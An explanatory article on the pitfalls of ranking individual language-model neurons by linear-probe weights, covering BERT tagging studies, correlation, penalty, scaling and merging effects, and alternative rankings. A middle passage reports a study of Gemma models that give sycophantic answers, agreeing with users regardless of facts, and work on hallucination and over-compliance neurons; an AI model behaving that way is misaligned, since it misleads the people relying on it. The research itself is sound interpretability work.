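# Pitfalls of ranking individual neurons by probe weights

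## What a neuron ranking is and what it is used to claim

A neuron ranking orders the individual units of a neural network by their presumed importance for some property of the input, such as the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, use these rankings to find the few units, among hundreds or hundreds of thousands, that are associated with a concept. The most common method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the units' activations and sort the units by the size of their weights in the probe. This takes little compute and can be done for any property that has labelled examples. Researchers first used the method to study grammar and now also apply it to hallucination and flattery in chat models.

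### Neurons, probes and weights

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, processes text in a stack of layers. For each word in a sentence, each layer outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector, which has 768 entries in the standard version of BERT. A neuron is one of these entries, so neuron 300 is the 300th number, and its activation is the value it takes on a given word. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in this sense, even though each entry is the output of a whole block of operations.

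Studies differ in which units they count as neurons. Studies of hallucination (fluent but false output) tend to count the units in the hidden layer of the feedforward block, a small network inside each layer of the model, and to pool them over all layers. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, choose from 348,160 such neurons in a single model, Gemma 3 4B. "Under 1% of neurons" can therefore mean seven units or three thousand, so a reader has to check which units a study counts.

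Now take a concrete task, the one that Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, use as their illustration: verb tense. Someone gathers sentences with verbs in them, runs the sentences through BERT, and stores the 768 numbers that one layer outputs for each verb, together with a label, present or past. A probe is a classifier that learns to predict the label from the stored numbers while BERT itself stays frozen. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum,

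$$s(h) = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_{768} h_{768} + b,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_j$ is the weight that training has given it, and $b$ is a constant. If $s$ is positive the probe predicts "past", otherwise "present". For a property with more than two values the probe has one set of weights for each label, and the label with the highest score wins.

The case for ranking by weight is visible in the formula. If $w_{300} = 2$ and $w_{301} = 0.01$, then raising neuron 300 by one unit moves the score by 2, while the same change in neuron 301 moves it by a hundredth. The sign only tells which tense the neuron favours, so one sorts by absolute value. (The comparison assumes that the two neurons vary over similar ranges, and it describes this probe's weights, which another probe need not share.)

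### The usual procedure

In practice the steps are these:

1. Run the frozen model over labelled text and record the activation vector of each labelled word. BERT cuts some words into pieces, so one also has to choose between the last piece, as Durrani and colleagues do, and the average of the pieces, as Antverg and Belinkov do.
2. Train a linear probe on these vectors, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small.
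3. Sort the neurons by absolute weight. With several labels there are several sorted lists to merge.
4. Keep the top-k set, meaning the first k neurons in the order, and train a new probe on those alone.
5. Report its accuracy beside that of a probe on all neurons, and preferably beside probes on random neurons and on the neurons from the bottom of the list.

For the merging in step 3, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) selects the neurons with the largest absolute weights for each label until they make up a small percentage of that label's total absolute weight. It then raises the percentage in steps and appends any new neurons. Some studies replace the retraining in step 4 with masking, which keeps the original probe and sets every activation outside the top-k set to zero at test time.

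Sorting neurons by weight is a shortcut, used because there are too many candidates to try them all. 768 neurons have 768! possible orderings, a number with about 1,900 digits, and there are roughly $10^{79}$ ways to choose 50 of them. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Antverg and Belinkov therefore treat all ranking methods as approximations.

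Even with unlimited computing power, a perfect ranking may not exist. Its first neuron would have to be the best single neuron, its first two the best pair, and so on for every k. Suppose neuron A predicts tense better than any other neuron alone, but B and C together predict it better than any pair that includes A. Then no ordering is right at both k = 1 and k = 2. Sorting by weight gives one order from one training run, and it is unclear how much can be concluded from that order.

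### What the early studies found

Before Dalvi and his co-authors, Radford and colleagues had used a classifier's weights to pick out neurons in their work on sentiment, as Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022) recount in their survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*. Dalvi and his co-authors turned the idea into a general procedure, which they called linguistic correlation analysis. They applied it to recurrent translation and language models, which predate transformers, training the probes on 20,000 sentences and testing them on 4,000.

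In English part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb, article and so on, a probe on all of the translation model's neurons reached 93.5% accuracy. Masking all but the top tenth of the ranked neurons reduced accuracy to 69.8%, and masking all but the bottom tenth reduced it to 15.8%. This 54-point gap was taken as evidence that the ranking was correct. Retraining the probe on each set shrank the gap to 8.5 points, with 89.1% for the top tenth and 80.6% for the bottom tenth.

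Much of the first gap probably follows from how masking works. The bottom neurons are the ones with tiny weights, so a probe that keeps its old weights and loses all its other inputs has almost nothing left to compute with. When the probe is retrained, the bottom neurons get new weights, and it recovers a good deal of the information from them too. Dalvi and colleagues reasonably concluded that the information is spread over many neurons, with more of it near the top of the list. Giving each word its most frequent tag, without using a network, scores 91.6% on this task, slightly above even the 91.2% of a probe retrained on the top fifth of the neurons.

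They also looked at single neurons, such as neuron 1902 in one of their models. It clearly distinguishes tense, taking high positive values on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative values on past-tense forms such as "misappropriated". For each label, they counted how many neurons make up a quarter of the total weight. Names of months needed only a couple, while nouns and verbs needed several dozen.

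Durrani and colleagues applied the procedure to four pre-trained language models, including BERT and XLNet. They joined all 13 layers of BERT's output (the embedding layer and 12 blocks) into one vector of 9,984 neurons and trained a single probe on it. To find a minimal set of neurons, they ranked them, retrained on the top 1%, and added 1% at a time until accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's. The table gives their results for BERT on four tagging tasks. Semantic tagging labels words by type of meaning, chunking divides a sentence into phrases, and CCG supertagging labels each word with its syntactic role in the whole sentence. The three middle columns come from masking and the last two from retraining.

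| Task | All 9,984 neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% | Size of minimal set | Accuracy of minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.04 | 90.16 | 28.45 | 16.86 | 400 | 95.86 |
| Semantic tags | 92.09 | 84.32 | 64.28 | 59.02 | 400 | 92.12 |
| Chunking | 95.01 | 89.01 | 75.83 | 66.82 | 1,000 | 94.99 |
| CCG supertags | 92.16 | 75.13 | 71.11 | 59.13 | 1,500 | 92.36 |

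The part-of-speech row supports the method well, since 4% of the neurons do as well as all of them. The CCG row supports it less, because a random fifth of the neurons comes within about four points of the top fifth. The paper attributes this to redundancy in how the model encodes syntax. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty partly by how wide a gap it opened between top and bottom neurons, so the gaps in the table are to some extent a result of that tuning.

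A probe can also score high by memorizing words, for example that "the" is an article, whatever the vector encodes about grammar. To check for this, Durrani and colleagues used a control task that gives every word type a random label, so a probe can solve it only by memorizing. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For part of speech in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.45 points with all neurons to 31.68 with the chosen 400, which they took as a sign that the selection works. Some of the rise must come from probe size alone, since a probe with 400 inputs has far fewer weights to memorize with than one with 9,984. Measuring selectivity on 400 random neurons would separate the effect of selection from the effect of size.

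From these numbers they concluded that simple properties are encoded in fewer neurons than complex ones, that interjections are encoded in fewer neurons than nouns, and that XLNet's top neurons are more exclusive to single properties than BERT's.

### Three claims from one list

Those conclusions go further than the measurements. The claim that 400 neurons predict part of speech as well as all 9,984 is about prediction. Saying that part of speech resides in those 400 neurons adds that it does not reside in the others, while saying that BERT relies on those neurons for part of speech is about what the model does with them. One list can seem to support all three claims, but each needs its own evidence and would justify a different action.

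The first kind of claim is about prediction, or detection. A property is decodable from a set of neurons if a probe can predict it from their activations, and accuracy on fresh data, compared with a sensible baseline, is enough to show that. It is also enough to justify building a monitor. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), developers increasingly use linear probes to monitor for toxicity, untruth or deception. Detection also justifies removing inputs to a downstream classifier. Sajjad and colleagues describe work that kept fewer than 10% of the neurons for several tasks, with more than 97% of the performance and up to 6.2 times the speed. Neither use requires these to be the "right" neurons, because a monitor is no worse if another set would do equally well.

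A claim that a property is localized in certain neurons requires showing that the other neurons lack it, or at least hold much less of it, and the accuracy of the top-k set cannot show this. The retrained bottom tenth in the translation model, at 80.6% against 89.1%, is the relevant kind of evidence, and it suggests a difference of degree. Researchers need localization to claim that syntax sits in the upper layers, or that one architecture concentrates a concept in fewer neurons than another. Deleting a piece of information by deleting its neurons also depends on localization, because a second copy elsewhere would preserve the information.

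Another claim is that the model uses a property's encoding in some neurons, meaning that changing those neurons changes its output with respect to that property. Probing can't establish this, because the probe is a separate classifier that plays no part in the model's computation. Testing it requires changing the activations while the model runs and observing the output. Dalvi and colleagues tried a version of this by setting neurons in the translation model to zero in the order of their grammar ranking. Translation got worse, but less so than when they removed neurons in an order that came from comparing separately trained models, without grammar labels. They had expected this, because a ranking for tagging need not pick out the neurons that matter for translation.

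The case for editing neurons rests on a claim about which ones the model uses. Sajjad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bau and colleagues changed the values of tense neurons in a translation model and so turned its output from present to past. Pruning the model itself, unlike trimming the inputs of a classifier that sits on top of it, rests on the same kind of claim. The engineer needs to know that the model can do without the lowest-ranked neurons, and a low probe weight is weak evidence for that. Durrani and colleagues also point out that zeroing unimportant neurons in a lower layer alters the important ones in the layers above.

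Recent work uses neuron rankings to choose which neurons to edit. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to make two Gemma models less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with users regardless of the facts. They trained a probe to recognize sycophantic answers, traced its weights back to the feedforward blocks through a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features), and fine-tuned only the roughly 3% of neurons with the largest weights. They distinguish detecting sycophancy from reducing it. In the smaller model, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. They also repeated the experiment with a probe on raw activations, whose largest weights, they report, differ strongly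 from those of the first probe. After this fine-tuning, the shares of sycophantic answers on the same three sets of questions were 50%, 54% and 86%. Because a different list of neurons changed the model in much the same way, it is harder to claim that the first list shows where sycophancy is located.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits a sparse probe to feedforward neurons and keeps fewer than 0.1% of them. These neurons predict hallucination better than an equal number of random neurons (78.4% against 61.7% on trivia questions, for one 7-billion-parameter model). The paper presents the same neurons both as indicators for detection and as precise points at which to intervene. Its interventions mostly concern over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a user's false premise or harmful request.

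A single study can also support detection, and localization only for very small sets of neurons, without giving evidence of use. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked at false answers to medical questions in four models. Their probes detected these with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86, where AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random false answer above a random correct one, and 0.5 is guessing. They ranked neurons by how well each one separates the two kinds of answer on its own, not by probe weight. The ranking helped only for sets smaller than about 50 neurons, and at 300 a random set did as well. Steering the top-ranked neurons did not reliably reduce false answers across 16 combinations of model and dataset.

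Antverg and Belinkov identify two pitfalls in the usual procedure. A probe's accuracy on its own top-k neurons depends on both the quality of the probe and the quality of the ranking, so a good probe can score well with a bad ranking. That accuracy also measures only what the neurons encode, which may differ from what the model uses.

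## How the choice of probe changes the ranking

A neuron's probe weight depends on the information the neuron holds, but also on its correlations with other neurons, how widely its activation varies, and the penalty the researcher chose for training the probe. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that these other influences make rankings by weight fragile, and proposed ranking neurons by how well they predict the probed property instead.

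Suppose the three neurons come from one layer, the property is again verb tense, and half of the verbs are in the past tense. Within each tense, each neuron's activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Neuron 1 averages 2 units higher on past-tense verbs than on present-tense ones, and neuron 3 averages 1 unit higher. Neuron 2 has the same average on both, so on its own it predicts tense no better than chance. Neurons 1 and 2 also both vary with something unrelated to tense, such as sentence length, which gives them a correlation of 0.9 within each tense. Neuron 3 is independent of both. The best cutoff on neuron 1 alone classifies 84% of verbs correctly, and the best cutoff on neuron 3 alone classifies 69% correctly.

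### A neuron that only cancels noise

On data like these, a linear probe with plenty of examples and no penalty arrives at the weights of linear discriminant analysis, a classical formula that multiplies the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ by the vector of mean differences $\delta$:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

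This gives $w_1 = 2/0.19 \approx 10.5$, $w_2 = -1.8/0.19 \approx -9.5$ and $w_3 = 1$. Neuron 2 holds no information about tense, but it ranks second, with a weight more than nine times as large in magnitude as that of neuron 3.

Neuron 2 gets this weight because it shares most of neuron 1's noise, so subtracting 0.9 times neuron 2 from neuron 1 removes most of it. The difference between the tenses stays at 2 units, while the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.44. Accuracy rises from 84% with neuron 1 alone to 99% with the pair. Adding neuron 3 to neuron 1 instead would have raised it only to 87%.

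So the weight correctly describes how the probe combines the neurons, but it isn't evidence that neuron 2 encodes tense. In this example, neuron 2 outranks neuron 3 whenever its correlation with neuron 1 exceeds about 0.41, so the correlation need not be as high as 0.9. Correlated neurons are common in real models. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, found the last layer the hardest to interpret and attributed this to the strong correlations among its neurons.

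### L1, L2 and elastic-net probes

Researchers rarely train a probe on hundreds of neurons without a penalty, because it would fit accidents of the training data. Fan and colleagues give the losses of the common linear probes, which fit into one formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{w} \log P_\theta(c \mid z(w)) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $z(w)$ is the vector of activations on word $w$, $c$ is the word's correct label, and $\theta$ holds the probe's weights. The sum is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. The term $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ adds up their squares, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each term counts. An L1 probe (the lasso) has only the $\lambda_1$ term, an L2 probe (ridge) has only the $\lambda_2$ term, and an elastic-net probe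 has both. In all three cases, neuron $n$'s score for concept $C$ is its absolute weight, $|\theta_C(n)|$.

L1 and L2 penalties act differently on small weights. Reducing a weight by 0.1 lowers the L1 penalty by $0.1\lambda_1$ however small the weight already is, so weights that contribute little go to zero. Under L2, the same reduction lowers the penalty less as the weight shrinks, so weights become small without reaching zero. Fan and colleagues accordingly describe L1 as suited to finding a few specialized neurons and L2 as suited to finding groups of correlated neurons. They describe the elastic net, which Dalvi and his co-authors used, as a compromise.

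In the three-neuron example, the weights in the table minimize $\tfrac12 w^\top\Sigma w - w^\top\delta + \lambda_1\lVert w\rVert_1 + \tfrac12\lambda_2\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. Without penalties, the discriminant formula above gives the solution, and the L2 term adds $\lambda_2$ to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$.

| Penalty | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
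| None | 10.53 | −9.47 | 1.00 | 1, 2, 3 | 99% |
| L1, $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ | 5.53 | −4.47 | 0.50 | 1, 2, 3 | 99% |
| L2, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 1.25 | −0.56 | 0.50 | 1, 2, 3 | 95% |
| L2, $\lambda_2 = 3$ | 0.53 | −0.12 | 0.25 | 1, 3, 2 | 91% |
| Elastic net, $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.25 | 1, 3, 2 | 89% |

Neurons 2 and 3 trade places in the ranking even though they are the same in every row. With an L2 penalty alone, they swap at a strength of about 1.17. An L1 penalty of 0.5 or an L2 penalty of 1 alone doesn't change their order, but the two together reverse it. The L1 probe also doesn't protect against the noise-cancelling neuron, which keeps about nine times the weight of neuron 3. If $\lambda_1$ rises to 1, only neuron 1 keeps a nonzero weight, so neurons 2 and 3 tie at zero and the sorting routine determines their order.

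Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, explain why the L2 penalty has this effect. They show that, for squared-error regression on standardized inputs (inputs rescaled to the same spread), ridge behaves like ordinary regression with every correlation between inputs divided by $1 + \lambda_2$, followed by a uniform shrinking of the weights. At $\lambda_2 = 3$, the correlation of 0.9 counts as only 0.225, so using neuron 2 to cancel noise no longer helps much. As $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the correlations no longer affect the weights, and each neuron's weight becomes proportional to its own relation with the label. A stronger L2 penalty therefore shifts a ranking from measuring how useful each neuron is in combination with the others towards measuring how much it differs between labels on its own.

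If the standardized inputs are uncorrelated, ridge divides every weight by the same number, and the lasso shrinks every weight by the same amount, stopping at zero. Neither penalty then changes the ranking of neurons by absolute weight, except that the lasso ties the neurons whose weights reach zero.

Most researchers choose the penalty's strength by accuracy on held-out data. With unlimited training data, they would choose almost no penalty in this example, and neuron 2 would rank second. With a few hundred words, they would usually choose a stronger penalty, and neuron 2 could drop to third. The amount of training data can thus change the ranking even when the neurons' true statistics stay the same.

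### Copies and units

Correlation causes a different problem when two neurons carry the same information. Suppose that two neurons are identical and that the probe needs a combined weight of 2 on them. Under L2, the penalty is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ for weights of 1 and 1 but $2^2 = 4$ for weights of 2 and 0, so the probe splits the weight equally. Under L1, the penalty is 2 for both options, and also for 1.5 and 0.5, so the loss doesn't determine which weights the probe learns. Zou and Hastie prove that any strictly convex penalty, including L2 and the elastic net, gives identical inputs identical weights, and that the lasso has no unique solution for such inputs.

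Either outcome can mislead a reader who starts at the top of the list. After an equal split, each copy has a weight of 1 and ranks below an unduplicated neuron with a weight of 1.5, although either copy alone could have had a weight of 2. The L1 probe may put one copy at the top and the other at the bottom, and which copy ranks higher can depend on the optimizer's starting point. Real neurons are seldom exact copies, but Zou and Hastie report that the lasso tends to select one of a group of highly correlated variables and drop the rest. They also prove that the elastic net gives two highly correlated variables similar weights if those weights have the same sign. The bound on the difference between the weights is proportional to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so it loosens as the L2 penalty gets weaker.

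The lasso also cannot select more inputs than there are examples. This limit matters for studies that pool feedforward neurons over a whole model. Cavus and colleagues count 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. With 2,000 labelled answers, for example, a lasso regression on all these neurons could give a nonzero weight to at most 2,000 of them. The size of the dataset would keep the list this short even if the concept were spread over 50,000 neurons.

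The ranking also depends on the scale of each neuron's activations. Suppose neuron 3's activations were all one twentieth of their present size. The neuron would hold the same information, but the unpenalized probe would need a weight of 20 instead of 1 to use it, so neuron 3 would rank first, ahead of neuron 1 at 10.5. With an L2 penalty of 3, the same change would instead lower neuron 3's weight to about 0.017, because the penalty discourages large weights, and neuron 3 would rank last.

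Zou and Hastie standardize all inputs before they apply a penalty, so that differences in activation scale don't distort the weights. One can do the same for a neuron ranking. If the probe has no penalty, one can instead multiply each weight by its neuron's standard deviation after training. This doesn't work with a penalty, because the penalty has already acted on the unscaled weights. Scale is most likely to distort a ranking when one probe covers several layers, as in the 9,984-neuron vectors of Durrani and colleagues, because a difference in typical activation size between layers can look like a difference in where the concept is encoded.

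### Merging the lists for several labels

For a property with more than two labels, such as part of speech, the ranking also depends on how the researcher merges the labels' lists of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (Appendix A.1) describe a flaw in the merging algorithm of Dalvi et al., which in their experience took the same number of neurons from each label. If label A has ten important neurons and label B has two, the first ten places go to five neurons for A and five for B, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones.

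Antverg and Belinkov instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight across all labels. This worked better in early experiments, and they consider it more suitable for large sets of labels. But averaging is biased against neurons that specialize in one label. With ten labels, a neuron with a weight of 3 for interjections and 0 for everything else averages 0.3, so it ranks below a neuron with weights of 0.5 or −0.5 on every label, which averages 0.5. Taking neurons equally per label keeps specialized neurons near the top.

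Averaging weights across labels can also give a misleading ranking if the probe has no penalty. A standard multi-label probe's predictions depend only on the differences between the labels' scores, so adding 5 to all of one neuron's weights leaves every prediction unchanged but would move that neuron to the top of the list. An L2 penalty prevents this by favoring the smallest weights that give the same predictions. Training a separate yes-or-no probe for each concept, as Fan and colleagues describe, avoids the averaging and gives one list per concept.

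### Ranking by performance: the greedy Gaussian method

The alternative that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues proposed makes no use of weights. It starts from an empty set and adds, one at a time, the neuron that most improves prediction on held-out words. If $F$ is the set chosen so far, the next neuron is

$$\arg\max_{n \notin F} \; \sum_{i} \log p\big(v^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}_{F \cup \{n\}}\big),$$

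where $v^{(i)}$ is the correct label of held-out word $i$ and $h^{(i)}_{F \cup \{n\}}$ contains its activations on the candidate set only. A neuron's place in the ranking is the step at which it joined.

With an ordinary probe, this is very slow. Choosing the first neuron out of 768 means training 768 probes, choosing the second means training 767 more, and choosing 50 takes some 38,000. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got around this by fitting a multivariate Gaussian to the activations for each label, with its own mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$. They then turned these into label probabilities with Bayes' rule:

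$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}.$$

A Gaussian over 768 neurons also gives the Gaussian for any subset of them, after deleting the unwanted entries of $\mu_v$ and the matching rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$. One round of training therefore provides a probe for any set of neurons. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) later did this another way, by training a single set of probe parameters that works for any combination of neurons.

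In the three-neuron example, greedy selection takes neuron 1 first because it predicts best alone. It then takes neuron 2, the noise-cancelling neuron, because neurons 1 and 2 together reach 99%, while neurons 1 and 3 reach 87%. The resulting order is 1, 2, 3, the same as for the unpenalized weights. Ranking by performance favors any neuron that helps prediction, including neurons that carry no information about tense on their own.

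The Gaussian classifier does remove the dependence on units, because rescaling a neuron rescales the fitted Gaussians in the same way and leaves the label probabilities unchanged. It can also use differences in variance, which a linear probe can miss. For example, a neuron might have the same average activation in both tenses but a standard deviation of 1 on present-tense verbs and 3 on past-tense verbs. Its mean difference is zero, and if it is independent of the other neurons, its linear weight is zero too. A Gaussian classifier can still use it to label about 74% of verbs correctly, by predicting "past" whenever the activation is far from the average.

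Greedy selection can miss the best combination of neurons because it never reconsiders a neuron it has already chosen. If neuron 1 in the example differs between tenses by 0.9 instead of 2, neuron 3 becomes the best single neuron, with 69% against 67%, and is chosen first. Its best partner is neuron 1, and together they reach 75%. Neurons 1 and 2 would reach 85%, but the method never tries that pair.

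The Gaussian assumption introduces another bias, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge. Two neurons that were informative about grammatical number in Portuguese had a joint distribution that was clearly not Gaussian. The Gaussian probe had not favoured them, and the researchers found them only by fitting a mixture of a Gaussian and the heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution. Antverg and Belinkov also point out that an informative neuron with an oddly shaped distribution is unlikely to improve the Gaussian probe's performance, so the probe doesn't select it.

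Researchers also have to make choices here that are similar to choosing a penalty. With more neurons than examples, the raw covariance matrix has no inverse, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues combine it with a prior that treats the neurons as uncorrelated. Like the L2 penalty, this pulls the estimated correlations toward zero. They score candidates by log-likelihood, which drops sharply for confident mistakes, rather than by accuracy. They also keep adding neurons up to 50 even when the score falls, because some neurons that lower the log-likelihood still raise accuracy.

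They applied the method to 36 languages, using the last layer of multilingual BERT and fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every context. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough for a grammatical property, and adding more helped little. For fastText, about 10 were enough. They compared the two using normalized mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the label that the probe removes. With two neurons, fastText scored 0.306, about twice BERT's score, and with 50 the gap narrowed to 0.053. They preferred this measure because accuracy can be misleading, which is a problem for any ranking study. For Latin, their probes averaged just over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label also scores 65%.

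These counts are the number of neurons the Gaussian probe needs. A property encoded in neurons with non-Gaussian activations would appear to need more neurons or to be weakly encoded, so the figure of 35 neurons depends on both BERT and the probe.

### Ranking without a probe

Antverg and Belinkov's mean-difference ranking leaves the probe out entirely. For each label $z$ one computes $q(z)$, the average activation vector over all words with that label. The score vector is then

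$$r = \sum_{z, z'} |q(z) - q(z')|,$$

with one entry per neuron, and the neurons with the largest entries come first. In the example the scores are proportional to 2, 0 and 1, so the order is 1, 3, 2. Neuron 2 is last because each neuron's score ignores the others. For the same reason, two identical neurons get the same full score, and neither loses rank for being duplicated.

Ranking each neuron by mean difference, without regard to the others, lowers prediction accuracy. The top two neurons by mean difference, 1 and 3, reach 87%, while the top two by unpenalized weight, 1 and 2, reach 99%. Neurons 1 and 2 are therefore the better choice for a tense detector limited to two inputs, but 1 and 3 are the right pair for a claim about where tense is encoded.

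The mean difference also depends on units, but it grows with the scale of the activations, while an unpenalized weight shrinks. If neuron 3's activations were 20 times larger, its score would be 20 and it would rank first, but its probe weight would fall to 0.05. The score also doesn't account for noise. A neuron with a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 ties with neuron 1, although it separates the tenses far less well. When there are many labels, summing over pairs favours neurons that divide the labels into halves. With ten labels, a neuron that is one unit higher on five of them separates 25 pairs, while a neuron that singles out one label separates nine.

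Two versions of the formula can rank neurons differently. Antverg and Belinkov take absolute differences between the values of one attribute, so for tense they compare past-tense verbs with present-tense verbs. Fan and colleagues subtract the mean over all other words from the mean over words with the concept, and don't take the absolute value. A neuron that is consistently low on past-tense verbs scores high in the first version and ranks at the bottom in the second. The comparison group matters even more, because comparing past-tense verbs with all other words also gives high scores to neurons that mark verbs of any tense.

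How much these differences matter in practice depends on what one measures. Across many models and features, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared several ways of choosing one to eight neurons for a probe, including an exact search that often hit its one-minute time limit. The best methods came within 1% of one another on F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that the probe flags. The simple mean difference did about as well as far more elaborate methods, and even random neurons held substantial information. A small probe can therefore work well with any of the best methods. But methods with matching scores can still choose different neurons, which matters for localization, and one has to measure the overlap between their choices to know how often this happens. The paper suggests finding candidate neurons and layers with a fast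 heuristic and then refining the choice with an exact method.

### From a decoder's weights to a pattern

Neuroscientists ran into the noise-cancelling problem before language-model researchers did. They train classifiers on brain recordings to tell, for example, whether someone is imagining moving their left or right hand, and plot the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed that such maps can mislead in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). In one of their examples, the best possible classifier gives a channel with no information about the condition twice the weight of the informative channel.

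Their explanation separates two kinds of model. A forward model describes how a signal produces the measurements, $x = a s + \varepsilon$, where $x$ holds the measured channels, $s$ is the signal, $\varepsilon$ is noise and the pattern $a$ gives how strongly each channel expresses the signal. A backward model, or decoder, recovers the signal from the measurements, $\hat{s} = w^\top x$. A linear probe is a decoder. Its weights have to both pick up the signal and suppress the noise, so they depend on the noise as well as the pattern, and $w$ need not resemble $a$.

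Haufe and colleagues also proved that every linear decoder has exactly one matching forward model whose noise is uncorrelated with the decoder's output. For a decoder with one output, the pattern of that model is

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s}),$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the measurements over all the data. To get a neuron's entry, one computes how strongly its activation varies together with the probe's score. The weights themselves have the right proportions only if the channels are uncorrelated with one another (and, for a ranking, on the same scale).

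Haufe and colleagues compared classifiers on simulated recordings with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. Only 10% of the data was signal, and 60% was a distractor that overlapped with it in some channels. Over 100 datasets, the weights of an unpenalized logistic classifier correlated with the true pattern at 0.44, those of an L1 classifier at 0.65 and those of an L2 classifier at 0.76. After the correction, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The raw weights also varied much more between datasets than the corrected ones. Although both penalties brought the weights closer to the true pattern, Haufe and colleagues warn against relying on them, because sparse weights can extract a signal that is spread over many channels.

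In the three-neuron example, the correction turns the unpenalized weights (10.5, −9.5, 1) back into a multiple of the mean differences, (2, 0, 1), so neuron 2 gets exactly zero. This is expected, because Haufe and colleagues show that for an ordinary least-squares decoder, the corrected pattern equals the covariance of each channel with the label, which can be computed without a decoder. In their simulation, that covariance recovered the true pattern as well as the corrected weights did. For an unpenalized linear probe on two labels, the corrected weights therefore give the same ranking as the mean differences, so there is no need to train the probe.

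The correction works less well for a penalized probe. With an L2 penalty of 3, the corrected entries are about 1.07, 0.36 and 0.58. They rank the neurons correctly (1, 3, 2), but neuron 2's entry is now a third of neuron 1's, although neuron 2's average doesn't differ between tenses. The penalty left some of the shared noise in the probe's output, and neuron 2 varies with that noise. Haufe and colleagues describe this effect in general and advise interpreting a pattern only together with the accuracy of its decoder.

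The correction doesn't remove the dependence on units either, because a covariance grows with the size of the activations. A correlation would solve that, but in the simulation the plain correlation between each channel and the label recovered the true pattern less well, at 0.87. The correlation dropped sharply in channels where the distractor was strong, even though the signal was just as strong there, because it measures how reliably a neuron moves with the label rather than how far, which is what a covariance measures.

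Correlated properties also stay mixed. If the past-tense sentences in a corpus come mostly from novels and the present-tense ones mostly from manuals, neurons that respond to literary style will have large entries for tense in both the mean difference and the corrected weights. Only different data can separate tense from style. The correction uses only recorded activations, so a high rank after correction is not evidence that the model uses a neuron.

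### What a published ranking has to disclose

Each of the choices above can reorder the list while the network and the labelled text stay fixed. A reader can't interpret or reproduce a neuron ranking without knowing the following:

- Whether the researchers standardized the activations, and if so whether they did it per neuron or per layer. In the example, this alone decides whether neuron 3 comes first or last.
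- The type and strength of the penalty, how they chose it, and whether the loss is a sum or an average over examples. In a sum, the same $\lambda$ counts for less as the dataset grows.
- The number of training examples, and for an L1 probe the number of nonzero weights, since the order below that point is arbitrary.
- How they merged the lists for several labels, and which words served as the comparison group.
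- For a greedy ranking, the selection score, the prior, and the data on which they scored the candidates. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fit their probe on one part of the data, selected neurons on a second and reported results on a third. Selecting and reporting on the same words would inflate the result.
- Whether the scores are raw weights, weights times standard deviations, covariance-corrected patterns or mean differences, and whether they took absolute values.

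## Why a ranking should not be scored by the probe that produced it

Researchers usually judge a ranking by the accuracy that the same kind of probe reaches on the top-k neurons. This accuracy depends on the quality of both the probe and the ranking, a problem Antverg and Belinkov call Pitfall I.

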